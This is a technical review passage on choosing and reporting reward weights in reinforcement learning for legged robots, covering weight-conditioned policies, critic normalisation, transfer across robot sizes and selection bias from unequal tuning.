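A weight-conditioned policy would also make it easier to tune weights automatically on a real robot, because trying new weights doesn't require training a new policy. A hundred 30-second trials would take 50 minutes plus resets, which is practical for Bayesian optimisation over a few weights.

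In simulation, Alegre and colleagues instead automated the choice of weights by freezing AMOR and training a second policy to set them from moment to moment. The second policy's reward came from a network trained to distinguish simulated movement from recorded movement. The average joint error was 9.55 degrees, down from 10.02 with equal weights. This is a modest gain over a weak baseline, since nobody had tuned the equal weights.

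### Walking robots with two or three groups

Mousa, Rachman and colleagues (2026), in *PROMO*, applied the idea to a Unitree Go2. Their adjustable reward is almost the same as the Unitree reward in the first section's table. It keeps seven of those terms at the same weights and adds a penalty for tilting. The operator sets only three numbers, which multiply the tracking, stability and efficiency groups of terms. Each number is between 0.1 and 0.8, and the three add up to 1. Three further terms, for air time, balanced use of the feet and posture, have fixed weights.

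Across the range of these three numbers, from the most tracking-heavy setting to the most efficiency-heavy one, the weight of effort relative to tracking increases by a factor of 64. For the steady trot in the first section, the tracking terms add 2.16 to the reward and the effort terms subtract 0.28. At the efficiency-heavy setting, these become 0.216 and 0.225, so the trot's total reward is about zero.

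That helps explain why a policy trained only for efficiency needed 1,700 to 1,900 iterations before its episodes reached full length, compared with 550 to 650 for PROMO. In PROMO, the same network also trains in episodes with strong tracking rewards, which probably helps it find a gait that it can then make more efficient.

In simulation, PROMO did about as well as policies trained separately for each goal:

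| Score | PROMO, set to that goal | Policy trained for that goal |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | 20.10 | 17.83 |
| Stability | −2.25 | −1.92 |
| Efficiency | −2.19 | −2.94 |
| Falls, across all settings | 8.4% | 12.6% |

PROMO does better against ordinary PPO than AMOR does. It has three groups to AMOR's seven and only has to walk on flat ground, so it has a much smaller range of behaviour to learn.

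A network can also learn to ignore the weights it is given, so Mousa and colleagues added a small bonus during training for acting differently under different weights. Across 100 random settings, the correlation between a group's weight and its score averaged 0.84.

The same policy then ran on a real Go2. These are averages over five trials in which the robot received the same recorded commands:

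| Setting | Energy (J/m) | Position error (m) | Velocity error (m/s) | Peak tilt (rad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 124.6 | 0.534 | 0.444 | 0.196 |
| Efficiency | 102.3 | 0.624 | 0.444 | 0.187 |
| Stability | 132.4 | 0.538 | 0.428 | 0.158 |
| Tracking | 169.6 | 0.405 | 0.493 | 0.281 |

Each setting did best on the measure its name suggests (energy, position or tilt). But the tracking setting had the largest velocity error, even though the tracking terms reward the robot for matching a commanded velocity, so an operator shouldn't rely on the label alone. It also had a larger velocity error than the balanced setting in separate fast and slow tests. Mousa and colleagues suggest that with this setting the robot reacts more aggressively to changes in the command, which reduces drift over a longer distance.

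In *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Namura, Hiromoto and colleagues, 2026), a Go2 carries two loose boxes stacked on a flat board. The reward terms form only two groups, with seventeen terms for movement and six for the boxes. The team trained one weight-conditioned policy and four ordinary policies with different fixed weights on the box group. The ordinary policies' results were close to part of the front that the weight-conditioned policy covered.

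The single policy used twice the computing resources of an ordinary one, so it saves computation when an engineer would otherwise train three or more. But part of its range was useless, because with less than 0.4 of the weight on the boxes, the robot often dropped them early and scored worse on both groups.

### Averaging the parameters of two policies

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, also leave the choice until after training, but their policies don't take the reward weights as an input. They train one network for each reward and then average the networks' parameters, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. With two networks, the result is

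parameters = (1 − λ) × parameters₁ + λ × parameters₂

and the user picks λ after testing several values. No further training is needed, and the robot runs only one network.

Most of their experiments involve language and images, but one trains a simulated humanoid with the reward

speed − α × (sum of squared actions)

One policy was trained with no penalty (α = 0) and the other with a penalty weight of 1. Changing λ, which sets the mix between the two in the average, moved the averaged policy from one behaviour to the other, and the averaged policies scored better than a straight line between the two original scores. Training directly with a penalty weight of 0.5 did slightly better than averaging, so it is the better choice if you already know you want that weight. Averaging is useful when you don't know which weight you want, because two training runs give you a policy for every value of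 λ.

Averaging the networks works only if they start from the same pretrained network and stay fairly similar. Two networks trained separately from scratch can do the same job with their neurons in a different order, so averaging them would mix unrelated neurons.

Extending this to a full walking reward would require each separate reward to include the task. Both humanoid rewards included speed, so both policies were rewarded for walking. A policy fine-tuned only for smoothness would probably learn to stand still, and averaging it with a walking policy might not give a smoother walk. The number of training runs also grows with the number of rewards, whereas AMOR needs one long run for all seven groups.

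### A separate critic for each reward group

Some projects also predict returns separately for each group of reward terms but keep the weights fixed, an approach older than AMOR. *SSR* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained an AgiBot X2 humanoid to cross stairs, gaps and platforms using a depth camera. Its reward has 22 terms in three groups, each with its own critic: 20 terms for locomotion, one for where the feet land, and one for how human the movement looks.

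*SSR* draws on *RobotKeyframing* (2024), which describes how to combine the critics. For each group, the program takes the advantages in a batch of data, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation. It then adds up the groups with a weight on each. With *SSR*'s group weights, the total is

A = 1.0 × A_locomotion + 0.25 × A_foothold + 0.2 × A_style

where each A on the right is a normalised advantage.

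Suppose the raw advantages typically vary by 4 for locomotion and by 0.1 for style. In an ordinary sum, style would have a fortieth of locomotion's influence, and the designer would have to notice and correct this. After normalisation, style has a fifth of locomotion's influence, which matches the ratio of their group weights. Multiplying the style reward by ten would then not change the policy's updates.

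This makes the group weights easier to choose, but it doesn't reduce the number of choices. In an ordinary sum of 22 terms, 21 ratios between weights matter. *SSR* also has 21, with 19 among its 20 locomotion terms and two among its three groups. Someone still had to choose a penalty weight of 6.0 for exceeding a torque limit and 0.2 for slipping.

Some projects drop the group weights, which amounts to setting them equal. *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking* (2025) adds the normalised advantages for locomotion, arm control and footstep timing. Footstep timing gets its own critic because its rewards come less often than the others. This may be the best reason to use several critics, as frequent rewards could otherwise drown out a rare one.

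*APEX* (2025), which trains legged robots to imitate reference motions, credits its two critics with making results less sensitive to the reward weights. That is plausible for the balance between groups of reward terms, but normalisation can't correct a bad ratio of weights within a group.

Normalisation has drawbacks too. The standard deviations change as the robot learns, so the effective trade-off between groups drifts even though the weights stay the same. If all the actions in a batch are about equally good for one group, that group's standard deviation is tiny, and dividing by it magnifies noise.

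### What the engineer still has to choose

Random sampling makes it difficult to train a weight-conditioned policy on all 22 weights without grouping them, because the policy would get very little practice at putting one term first. When two weights are drawn as in AMOR, one of them exceeds 0.8 in 40 per cent of episodes. With seven weights, this happens in about one episode in 2,200. With 22, a weight exceeds even 0.5 in only about one episode in 95,000. Namura and colleagues say that learning good, varied trade-offs becomes increasingly difficult with four or more objectives.

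Some terms shouldn't be adjustable. Mousa and colleagues tried removing their three fixed terms, mixing them into the adjustable groups, or making them a fourth group. The fall rate rose from 6 per cent to as much as 21.8 per cent.

But grouping limits what users can adjust after training. Namura and colleagues' penalty on foot forces is in the same group as speed tracking and 15 other terms. If the robot stamps its feet, raising that group's weight also pushes the robot to track its commanded speed more closely. Changing the foot penalty alone would require another training run, so the weights inside each group still need tuning by a slower method, such as a search over fixed weights.

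With two or three groups, a person can also pick the final weights by watching the robot. Namura and colleagues trained a second network to pick them, and it updates the two weights every 0.08 seconds. This network set a higher reward weight for the boxes while the robot climbed and descended a slope than when the robot set off on flat ground. The real robot succeeded in 68 of 80 trials, compared with 54 for an ordinary policy. Changing the weights may not account for the whole gain, because the weight-conditioned policy had also trained with twice as many simulated robots.

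In simulation, the second network succeeded in 69.9 per cent of trials, compared with 73.8 per cent for the best fixed setting for each terrain and load. Finding those settings required a sweep over the test conditions, which a team may not be able to run for every place the robot will go. The second network needed its own reward, a weighted sum of six terms for following commands and keeping the boxes steady, and the team set those weights by hand.

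## One set of weights on many robots

A weight-conditioned policy lets an engineer change the reward weights on the same robot. More often, the engineer has a new robot and wants to reuse the weights that worked on the last one. Basic physics suggests that this shouldn't work, because most penalty terms measure physical quantities, such as torque in newton-metres, that depend on the robot's size and mass.

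### Making a robot 1.6 times longer

The Unitree Go2 weighs 15.7 kg with its battery, according to *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026). Suppose somebody built a copy 1.6 times as long, wide and tall from the same materials:

- Its volume, and so its mass, would be 1.6³ = 4.1 times as large, or about 64 kg.
- The torque a joint needs to hold the body up is a force multiplied by a distance. The distance also grows by 1.6, so the torque would be 1.6⁴ = 6.6 times as large.
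- The penalty squares the torque, so with the same reward weight it would be 1.6⁸ = 43 times as large.

In the steady trot from the first section, the torque penalty is 0.24 per step. For the large copy it would be 10.3, while the two tracking terms together add at most 2.25, so falling over immediately would score better than walking. To restore the original balance, the engineer would need to cut the torque weight from 0.0002 to about 0.0000047.

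Rescaling the whole reward wouldn't help, because other terms change by different amounts. The table assumes the large robot uses the same gait at its natural pace, which is slower because longer legs swing more slowly.

| Squared quantity | Power of length | Change at 1.6 times the length |
|---|---|---|
| Joint torque | 8 | × 43 |
| Foot force | 6 | × 17 |
| Body height error, same proportion of leg length | 2 | × 2.6 |
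| Joint acceleration | −2 | × 0.39 |

With unchanged weights, the torque penalty would grow 110 times relative to the acceleration penalty.

A payload has a similar but milder effect. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* trains the Go2 with up to 7 kg added to its trunk. The full 7 kg raises the robot's mass by 45 per cent and roughly doubles the squared torque it needs to stand.

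### Motors, joints and posture

Real robots aren't scaled copies of one another, partly because of their motors. When Bohlinger and Peters resize simulated robots in *Shape Your Body*, they multiply the masses by the cube of the size factor but the torque limits only by the factor itself. A joint that needs 10 N m to hold a standing posture and can supply 23.7 would need 66 N m at 1.6 times the size, but could supply only 38. No torque weight could make the larger robot stand in the same posture without stronger motors, so it would need those or straighter legs.

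A torque near one robot's limit can therefore be far below another's. In *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion*, the hip motors can produce 23.7 N m on the basic quadruped and 200 N m on the humanoid. A torque of 20 N m is close to the limit on the quadruped and a tenth of the limit on the humanoid, yet it receives the same penalty. Dividing each torque by the motor's limit before squaring would correct this.

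Averaging a penalty over joints stops it from growing with the joint count, but can also dilute it. Bohlinger and Peters model the Unitree G1 humanoid with 23 joints, while Sabatini and colleagues control 37, including the fingers. If the 14 extra joints hardly move, averaging over all 37 cuts the penalty for the same gait to 62 per cent of its value with 23.

Robots also differ in control rate. *Network-Co-Designed Dynamic Sparsification for Dependable Distributed Robot Learning over 3GPP Networks* (2026) multiplies the whole reward by the timestep, but this does not correct the action-rate penalty.

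The action-rate penalty also depends on the action scale, the number that converts the policy's output into a joint angle. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* uses 0.3 for quadrupeds and 0.75 for humanoids. To move a joint's target by 0.15 radians, a quadruped's policy changes its output by 0.5 and a humanoid's by 0.2. The penalty squares these changes, giving 0.25 and 0.04, so the same weight penalises the quadruped about six times as much for the same movement. Someone comparing two published action-rate weights would first have to look up both action scales.

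Many rewards also penalise joints for leaving a nominal posture, which someone has to define for each type of body. With that study's weight of 14.4 on the average squared deviation, a nominal posture wrong by 0.5 radians at every joint would subtract 3.6 per step from a correctly standing robot's reward, more than the 3.0 it gets for perfect tracking.

### How published weights differ

*Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) trains a single system on several quadrupeds and keeps the default weights that Isaac Lab supplies for each robot. It lists weights for seven ANYmal and Unitree robots, but these amount to three distinct sets:

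| Term | ANYmal B, C and D | Unitree A1, Go1 and Go2 | Unitree B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed tracking | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Turning-rate tracking | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Feet air time | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Body tilt | −5.0 | −2.5 | −5.0 |
| Joint torque | −0.000025 | −0.0002 | −0.00002 |
| Unwanted contacts | −1.0 | – | – |

The weights on vertical speed, roll and pitch rate, joint acceleration and action rate are the same for all seven.

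The torque weights at least change in the direction that physics predicts. The B2 weighs about 60 kg, close to the enlarged Go2 in the example, so scaling would call for a torque weight about 36 times smaller than the Go2's. The listed weight is ten times smaller. The B2's speed-tracking weight is also lower, so its torque weight is only 6.7 times smaller relative to speed tracking. Part of the gap may be because the B2 isn't an exact enlargement of the Go2. But the acceleration weight is identical on every robot, so some of these weights were probably copied rather than tuned.

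Boston Dynamics' Spot has its own reward terms and weights, and earns a reward of about 350 per episode, compared with about 25 for the ANYmal D. To stop Spot from dominating the shared training, the system divides each robot's reward by a running estimate of how widely that robot's returns vary. This puts the robots' rewards on a similar scale without changing the ratios between each robot's weights.

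Sabatini and colleagues also share one set of weights across the A1, Go1 and Go2, and another across the ANYmal B and D. Their robots walk on rough ground, whereas the table above is for flat ground. The air-time weight for the small Unitree robots is 0.01 on rough ground and 0.25 on flat ground. For the ANYmals, the torque weight is 0.00001 on rough ground and 0.000025 on flat ground. The published weights can differ as much between terrains as between robots.

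The two humanoids in the same study each have their own weights. The H1 has no torque penalty, and the G1's torque weight is 0.00000015, about 1,300 times smaller than the Go2's. Neither humanoid has a penalty on vertical speed, probably because a body on two legs rises and falls with every step. The G1's weight on turning is twice the H1's. *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* also uses different weights for different humanoids. Its largest tracking weight is 10 for the H1 and 30 for the Fourier N1, compared with 3 for the ANYmal D.

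Menlo goes further and sets the posture tolerances for its Asimov humanoid joint by joint:

| Joint | Typical tolerance |
|---|---|
| Hip pitch, knee | 0.5 |
| Hip roll | 0.25 |
| Hip yaw, ankle pitch | 0.2 |
| Ankle roll | 0.12 |

The ankle tolerances are tight because the mechanism in Asimov's ankles limits how far they can move. If the reward divides each error by its tolerance and squares the result, it penalizes an ankle-roll error 17 times as much as an equal hip-pitch error. On a robot with more flexible ankles, the same tolerances would restrict the gait for no reason.

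Asimov's narrow stance makes it easier to tip sideways, so Menlo added penalties on body rotation and angular momentum. Menlo also penalises foot forces above about 350 N. An 80 kg humanoid standing still would put more than that on each foot, so this threshold can't transfer to a much heavier robot, whatever the penalty's reward weight.

### A thousand generated robots

*Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* used nearly the same weights on 1,012 simulated robots. A program generated 348 humanoids, 332 quadrupeds and 332 six-legged robots, varying their overall size, thigh and calf lengths, the knees' range of motion, and the number of knee joints per leg, from zero to three.

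The team then trained a separate PPO policy for each robot, which took about five days on 160 GPUs, or 19 GPU-hours per robot. Trying ten sets of weights on each robot would have taken about 50 days, so the team had good reason to want one reward for all the robots.

The reward has 18 terms. The team reports that one set of coefficients worked on every robot, but for the final experiments it changed four of them on the humanoids to improve the style of the gait:

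| Term | Quadrupeds and six-legged robots | Humanoids | Change relative to speed tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed tracking | 2.0 | 3.0 | – |
| Turning-rate tracking | 1.0 | 1.5 | None |
| Deviation from nominal posture | 14.4 | 43.2 | Doubled |
| Foot force | 0.008 | 0.006 | Halved |

Only four numbers changed, but raising both tracking weights by half also made the other 14 penalties a third weaker relative to tracking.

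Several parts of the design help the coefficients transfer between robots. The reward averages joint and foot terms. Penalties for nearing a joint's limits start at 90 per cent of that joint's own range or top speed, so they adjust to each robot. All robots of one type share a nominal posture, an action scale and a set of motor gains, which determine how stiffly each joint follows its target. These settings differ between the three types, so some choices that affect the penalties still depend on the robot's body.

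A curriculum also multiplies the penalties by a factor that starts at zero. The factor rises by 0.01 when the robot finishes an episode without falling and with an average speed error below 0.4 m/s, and otherwise drops by 0.01. If the torque penalty is too strict for a long-legged robot, the factor can settle below 1. The robots therefore share a table of coefficients but may not receive the same penalties, which may be a large part of why one table was enough.

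The test for raising the factor is fairly easy to pass. A robot told to walk at 0.3 m/s could pass it by standing still. The test also doesn't measure gait quality.

The study's main results come from a later stage, in which one network learned to imitate the separate policies. The team scored this network by its average reward on robots it hadn't seen, then ran it on two real robots, a Go2 and an H1. The Go2 walked over grass, cobblestones and gravel, and limped steadily with one knee restricted to 20 per cent of its range. The H1 walked on flat ground in a lab, though less well. Neither robot was in the training set, but their dimensions partly inspired the basic designs. The shared weights thus produced gaits good enough to work on hardware. No robot in the study had weights of its own, so the results don't show how much better a Go2 or H1 would walk with weights tuned for it.

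The thousand robots also vary more in shape than in size. Their overall size ranges only from 0.8 to 1.2 times the basic design, and all robots of a given type have the same motors and distribution of mass. A reward that works on a quadruped with short thighs and three knees per leg could still fail on one that weighs 60 kg.

### Fifty real designs

*Multi-Embodiment Locomotion at Scale with extreme Embodiment Randomization* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2025) tested a much wider range of sizes. It trained one policy on models of 50 existing robots, from the palm-sized Bittle to the humanoid Atlas, with the same reward coefficients for all. A success-based factor again scaled the penalties. By the end of training this factor averaged 0.88 across the robots, so at least some of them still had reduced penalties.

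The resulting policy walked well in every direction on a real H1. The team also trained versions without one of the robots, then tested each version on the robot it had not seen. The real Go2 walked very well, but the Booster T1 humanoid regularly fell when turning or walking backwards. Those falls are weak evidence about the weights, since the policy had never trained on a T1.

Their 2026 follow-up, *Shape Your Body*, scales some of the reward's targets to the robot. In the thousand-robot study, the target was for each foot to spend 0.5 seconds in the air per step, whatever the robot's size. The follow-up sets the target at 0.4 times a measure of the robot's size and penalises shorter steps, so a robot twice as large must keep its feet up twice as long to avoid the penalty. A swinging leg behaves roughly like a pendulum, whose period grows with the square root of its length, so 1.4 times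 as long would be more natural. The scaled target is probably better than a fixed one, but it may be too long for the largest robots.

Other terms are only partly adjusted. The height penalty measures the error from each robot's own standing height, but in metres, so if one robot is five times as tall as another and both sink by 10 per cent, the taller one receives 25 times the penalty. The torque term has the same coefficient for every robot and no correction for mass.

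Bohlinger and Peters describe the nominal joint positions and motor gains as the only settings that differ between robots. However, their robot table also lists an action scale for each robot, ranging from 0.2 to 0.75. This difference alone changes the action-rate penalty for the same movement of a joint's target by a factor of up to 14.

### Learning to walk and walking well

The size of the torque penalty helps reconcile the thousand-robot and fifty-robot results with the scaling argument, which they seem to contradict. With 10 N m at every joint, Bohlinger and Peters' torque penalty is 0.04, while the tracking reward can reach 3.0. On a robot 1.6 times longer, the penalty would be 1.7. Good walking could still earn a positive reward on both robots, so both could learn. But the penalty would put almost no pressure on the small robot to save torque, and it might make the large one lose a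 lot of tracking accuracy.

Mild weights can therefore let many robots learn to walk without giving each one a good gait. The four changes for humanoids fit this explanation, since the team made them to improve style after the original coefficients had worked.

*Shape Your Body* also reports returns for three robots trained separately with the shared weights. Out of a maximum of 62 per episode, the Go2 scored 41, the MIT Humanoid 30 and a six-legged robot called Golem 20, all in their standard designs. Golem may follow commands less accurately, or it may walk equally well but receive larger penalties; the return alone doesn't show which.

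*PolyMorph* (2026) most directly tests normalising the reward. It trains a single policy for robots that include the ANYmal C, Cassie, Atlas and several small quadrupeds, and compares versions with and without rewards normalised for each robot's body. It uses the same reward function to compute both versions' final scores. Without normalisation, the score was lower, and robots differed more in how often their episodes ended early.

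This is good evidence for normalising rewards when many robots share one network, where a robot with large penalties can dominate the updates. It is weaker evidence about copying weights to a robot that trains alone. The comparison tests the normalisation only as a whole, so it doesn't show whether correcting for mass, size or joint count matters most.

Most of the individual corrections rest on reasoning rather than experiments. Neither of the large studies compares its averaging over joints and feet with summing, and no published work compares the size-based air-time target with a fixed one. Researchers have tested penalty curricula on single robots such as Solo12, but those tests don't show whether a curriculum lets one set of weights suit more robots. Multiplying by the timestep needs less testing, because its effect on steady terms follows from arithmetic. Both large studies ran every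 robot at 50 steps a second, so neither tested whether weights transfer between control rates.

An engineer moving a reward to a new robot can correct the torque weight before training. To do this, the engineer holds both robots in their nominal postures in the simulator, records the squared torques, and multiplies the old weight by the ratio of the old robot's total to the new robot's. Terms such as foot force depend on movement, so matching them requires a first policy that walks, which a penalty curriculum can help produce. The engineer can then adjust each weight until the term contributes about as much as it did on the old robot. This keeps the old balance between terms, which may be wrong for the new robot if, like Asimov, it has a narrow stance and ankles that barely roll.

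## What papers report about weights and tuning effort

Published tables of weights often don't show how the team found them, although most researchers seem to tune by trial and error.

### How common trial and error is

In the survey by Booth and colleagues, 22 of 24 practitioners had used trial and error on their latest reward. All had designed a reward within the past year, half of them for a robotics task. Fifteen had started from a reward someone else had written, so a weight in a new paper may have passed through several projects without anyone recording why it has that value. Six had judged their changes by plotting the total reward, which isn't comparable across different weights.

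Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. Eight of the research teams described their design process in correspondence. All eight wrote the reward as a weighted sum, then adjusted the weights or terms by hand until the car drove acceptably. Booth and colleagues cite this as a finding about all the surveyed publications, but the other 11 teams' design processes are unknown.

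Knox and colleagues also studied ten of the publications in detail. Only one gave the full reward function, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end an episode. For the other nine, the team had to ask the authors. Without those details, a reader can't work out what the weights reward, as the table-wiping arm's unusual discount factor showed.

Both samples are small, and neither focuses on legged robots. Knox and colleagues suspect from informal conversations that trial and error is just as common in other fields.

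### Two recent robot papers

The table below compares two papers whose weights earlier sections used. Two papers are too few to show how common each omission is.

| Information | Zhong and colleagues (Go2 with an arm) | *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* (one quadruped, two humanoids) |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Yes, for both training stages | Yes, for each robot |
| Kernel tolerances | For speed, but not for turning or arm tracking | Yes, for every tracking term |
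| Timestep scaling | Yes, 0.005 seconds | Not in the reward definitions |
| Schedule | Two stages, with conflicting switch times | No curriculum |
| Number of tuning runs | No | Not in the reward section |
| Rejected weights | No | Not in the reward section |
| Several training seeds | No | Yes, five policies per method |

Both papers give far more detail than most of the driving papers, but a reader still couldn't rebuild either reward with confidence. Zhong and colleagues first train the legs alone, then add the arm and change several weights. The weight on speed tracking falls from 1.0 to 0.7, and the penalty for wrong body posture rises from 5 to 10. These changes happen after 8,000 iterations according to the reward appendix, but after 10,000 according to the main text and the table of training settings.

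Two weights in the same reward also seem to have the wrong sign. One multiplies the squared contact force above a limit, and the other multiplies the squared speed of any foot on the ground. Both terms should restrain the feet, but both weights are +4.0, so the printed formulas would reward the robot for stamping and sliding. The separate penalty for slipping has a weight of only −0.04. The real robot walked and picked up objects, so the code probably contains a minus sign or a different formula.

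*Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* has a similar problem with its kernels. The text calls them Gaussian, which implies a squared error, but the printed formula has no square, so anyone using the reward table has to guess which form is right. For the quadruped's body tilt, which has a scale of 0.01, an error of 0.05 earns 0.7 per cent of that term's maximum reward under the printed formula and 78 per cent with a square.

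The paper also says humanoids need more reward tuning. Its quadruped reward has 11 terms and its H1 humanoid reward has 16, which fits that remark, but the tables don't show which defect each extra term fixed.

### How unequal tuning distorts comparisons

Most robot-learning papers compare a new method with an older one, the baseline. The team often tunes the reward while developing the new method and then trains the baseline on the same reward. Both methods have identical weights, but the team chose those weights by testing only the new method. Knox and colleagues warn that such comparisons tend to favour the algorithm used during tuning.

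The advantage comes partly from luck and partly from fit. To isolate the luck, suppose 40 sets of weights are equally good, each scoring 70 on average with a standard deviation of 5 between training runs. If each set is trained once, the best of the 40 runs will score about 80.8 on average. Reporting that score would overstate the new method's average by almost 11 points.

Now suppose the sets really do differ in quality, also with a standard deviation of 5 around 70. The new method and the baseline are equally good overall, but weights that suit one reveal nothing about the other. The expected scores are then:

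| Comparison | New method | Baseline | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 40 runs against one baseline run with the same weights | 85.3 | 70 | 15.3 |
| Same weights, both methods retrained with new seeds | 77.6 | 70 | 7.6 |
| Baseline gets its own 40 trials, then both retrain with new seeds | 77.6 | 77.6 | 0 |

Luck accounts for half of the first gap, and running new seeds removes it. Anyone who repeats the experiment will still find the other 7.6 points, but they come from tuning rather than from the method, and only tuning the baseline removes them.

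The example is extreme, because good weights often carry over to some extent. If they carried over perfectly, the second gap would also be zero. An engineer also learns from each run, so hand tuning isn't 40 independent draws. But keeping the highest-scoring run favours lucky runs however the engineer chose the weights.

Booth and colleagues point out that ablations have the same weakness. If the team tuned the reward for the complete method, removing a part may hurt performance just because the reward no longer fits. Zhong and colleagues removed the module that adjusts the robot's posture after a motor fault. With one motor at a tenth of its strength, the robot stayed up in 90.2 per cent of trials without the module and 91.8 per cent with it. The paper reports no repeated training runs, so a difference this small could come from the random seed or the reward rather than the module.

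The gap to the main baseline, Robo-Duet, is much larger. With a motor completely dead, Robo-Duet stayed up in 29.4 per cent of trials and the new method in 80.8 per cent. This 51-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the new reward includes two terms written for motor faults, and the paper doesn't state whether Robo-Duet was trained with them, so the new modules may not account for the whole gap.

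Tuning a method's other settings raises the same issue. *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* tried nine versions of the central mathematical function in its motion encoder. It published the results and chose one version that did reasonably well on all robots instead of the best version for each, which limits the bias. Still, the closest competing method scored within one standard deviation of it on both types of robot. If only one version of that method was tried, a few more attempts might have closed the gap.

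### Fixes for selection bias

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "maximisation bias" for the luck component. The paper discusses learning settings rather than reward weights, but its remedies apply to both.

The simplest remedy is to tune in two stages, as Dierkes and colleagues did. They picked the best setting, then retrained it with new seeds and reported only the scores from the retraining. Patterson and colleagues warn that the second stage can make a team overconfident. A hundred new runs measure the chosen setting precisely, but the first stage may have missed a better one.

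To show that uncertainty, they propose a resampling method:

1. Train every setting several times, for example ten.
2. For each setting, draw ten of its ten scores at random, allowing repeats, and average them.
3. Record the highest average across all settings.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and report the mean and spread of the recorded values.

This requires no training beyond step 1. The spread is useful, but the mean is still too high because step 3 always takes a maximum. With the 40 equally good settings above and ten runs of each, the mean would be about 74.7, when the true value is 70. The chosen setting therefore still needs to be run with new seeds.

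Patterson and colleagues recommend trying the same number of settings for every method. They would rather give the baseline a small advantage than risk overstating the new method's performance. They also suggest testing on tasks where the baseline's inventors reported good results, since the inventors had a strong incentive to tune it well.

Patterson and colleagues showed how much this can matter by rerunning a well-known experiment. The original SAC paper used five runs to compare SAC with an older algorithm, DDPG, on a simulated running robot called Half Cheetah, and the rerun used 30. SAC's average was lower than the published one until they added 10,000 steps of random movement at the start of training, which the original code included but the paper didn't mention. Even then, the runs varied more than the original results suggested. With better settings, DDPG was competitive with SAC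 and probably better, as long as neither algorithm had the random phase.

When a robot learns to walk in 20 minutes, giving the baseline its own 40 tuning trials takes about 13 hours on one GPU, so compute is a weak reason not to do it. It is a stronger reason for Zhong and colleagues, whose training lasts 80,000 iterations. A check that takes less compute is to tune one reward for each method and train both methods on both rewards, as Seo and colleagues did with PPO and FastTD3. If each method wins on its own reward, the results reflect the rewards more than the methods.

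### Code, logs and records of failure

Released code can settle many questions that a printed table leaves open. Patterson and colleagues found SAC's missing random phase by reading its code. *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* promises to release its full implementation on publication, including every reward definition and training configuration, which would show whether its kernels square the error. But a configuration file normally contains only the final weights, so it can't show how the team found them.

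A public log can. *Cyclops Reorient*, an undated log on Hugging Face, covers 14 training runs for a robot hand that turns an object. It lists all ten weights for every run, even the ones that didn't change:

| Runs | What changed |
|---|---|
| 1 | Default weights |
| 2–6 | One weight at a time |
| 7–11 | The reward for correct orientation and the penalty for losing the object, together |
| 12–14 | A new reward for fingertip contact and different collision settings, with one more weight changed in run 14 |

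Because the log is complete, readers can compare runs in ways its creators may not have planned. Runs 7 and 12 have the same ten weights, as do runs 9 and 13, so any difference in results within each pair should come from the code changes or chance. The log also records changes to the learning settings, such as a tenfold increase in PPO's reward for exploring.

The log's main weakness is that it contains no results. The penalty for losing the object starts at −100, and the later runs use −20 or −10. This suggests that the smaller penalties worked better, but the log doesn't show by how much, or whether the hand began dropping things. A success rate and a one-line description of each run would have made it far more useful. The 14-wave record of the DHAV1 quadruped does include scores and failures, such as the run in which every robot fell.

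### A minimal reporting list

Most of the items below would fit in an appendix or a configuration file.

| Item | What a reader could check |
|---|---|
| Formula, sign, weight and tolerance of every term, with units | Whether the reward encourages the intended behaviour, and how large each term is in a typical gait |
| Control rate, timestep multiplier, discount factor, clipping and the rules for ending an episode | Whether weights from two papers are comparable, and whether falling early could pay |
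| Start value, end value and trigger of every schedule | Whether the final weights would work from the start of training |
| Where the first weights came from, and which algorithm the team used while tuning | Whether the reward may favour one method |
| Number and length of tuning runs for each method, including baselines | How much of a gap could come from unequal tuning |
| Rejected weights, with a score and the observed defect | How sensitive the robot is to each weight, and which settings to avoid |
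| A task metric that stayed fixed throughout tuning | Whether behaviour improved or only the reward changed |
| Individual results from new seeds | Whether the result depends on a lucky run |

Knox and colleagues distinguish between two reasons for changing a reward. If a rollout reveals a requirement the team had forgotten, such as a steady pelvis, changing the reward to include it improves the description of the task. If the team changes the reward because the algorithm was learning slowly, the change is part of the training method. Labeling each change with its reason lets the next user see which terms define the task and which ones they can drop when they switch algorithms.

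The number of tuning runs is probably the easiest item to add, since it takes one sentence. Combined with the spread between seeds, it gives a rough upper estimate of how much luck raised a reported best score. The estimate is about 2.2 standard deviations for 40 single runs and about 1.2 for five.
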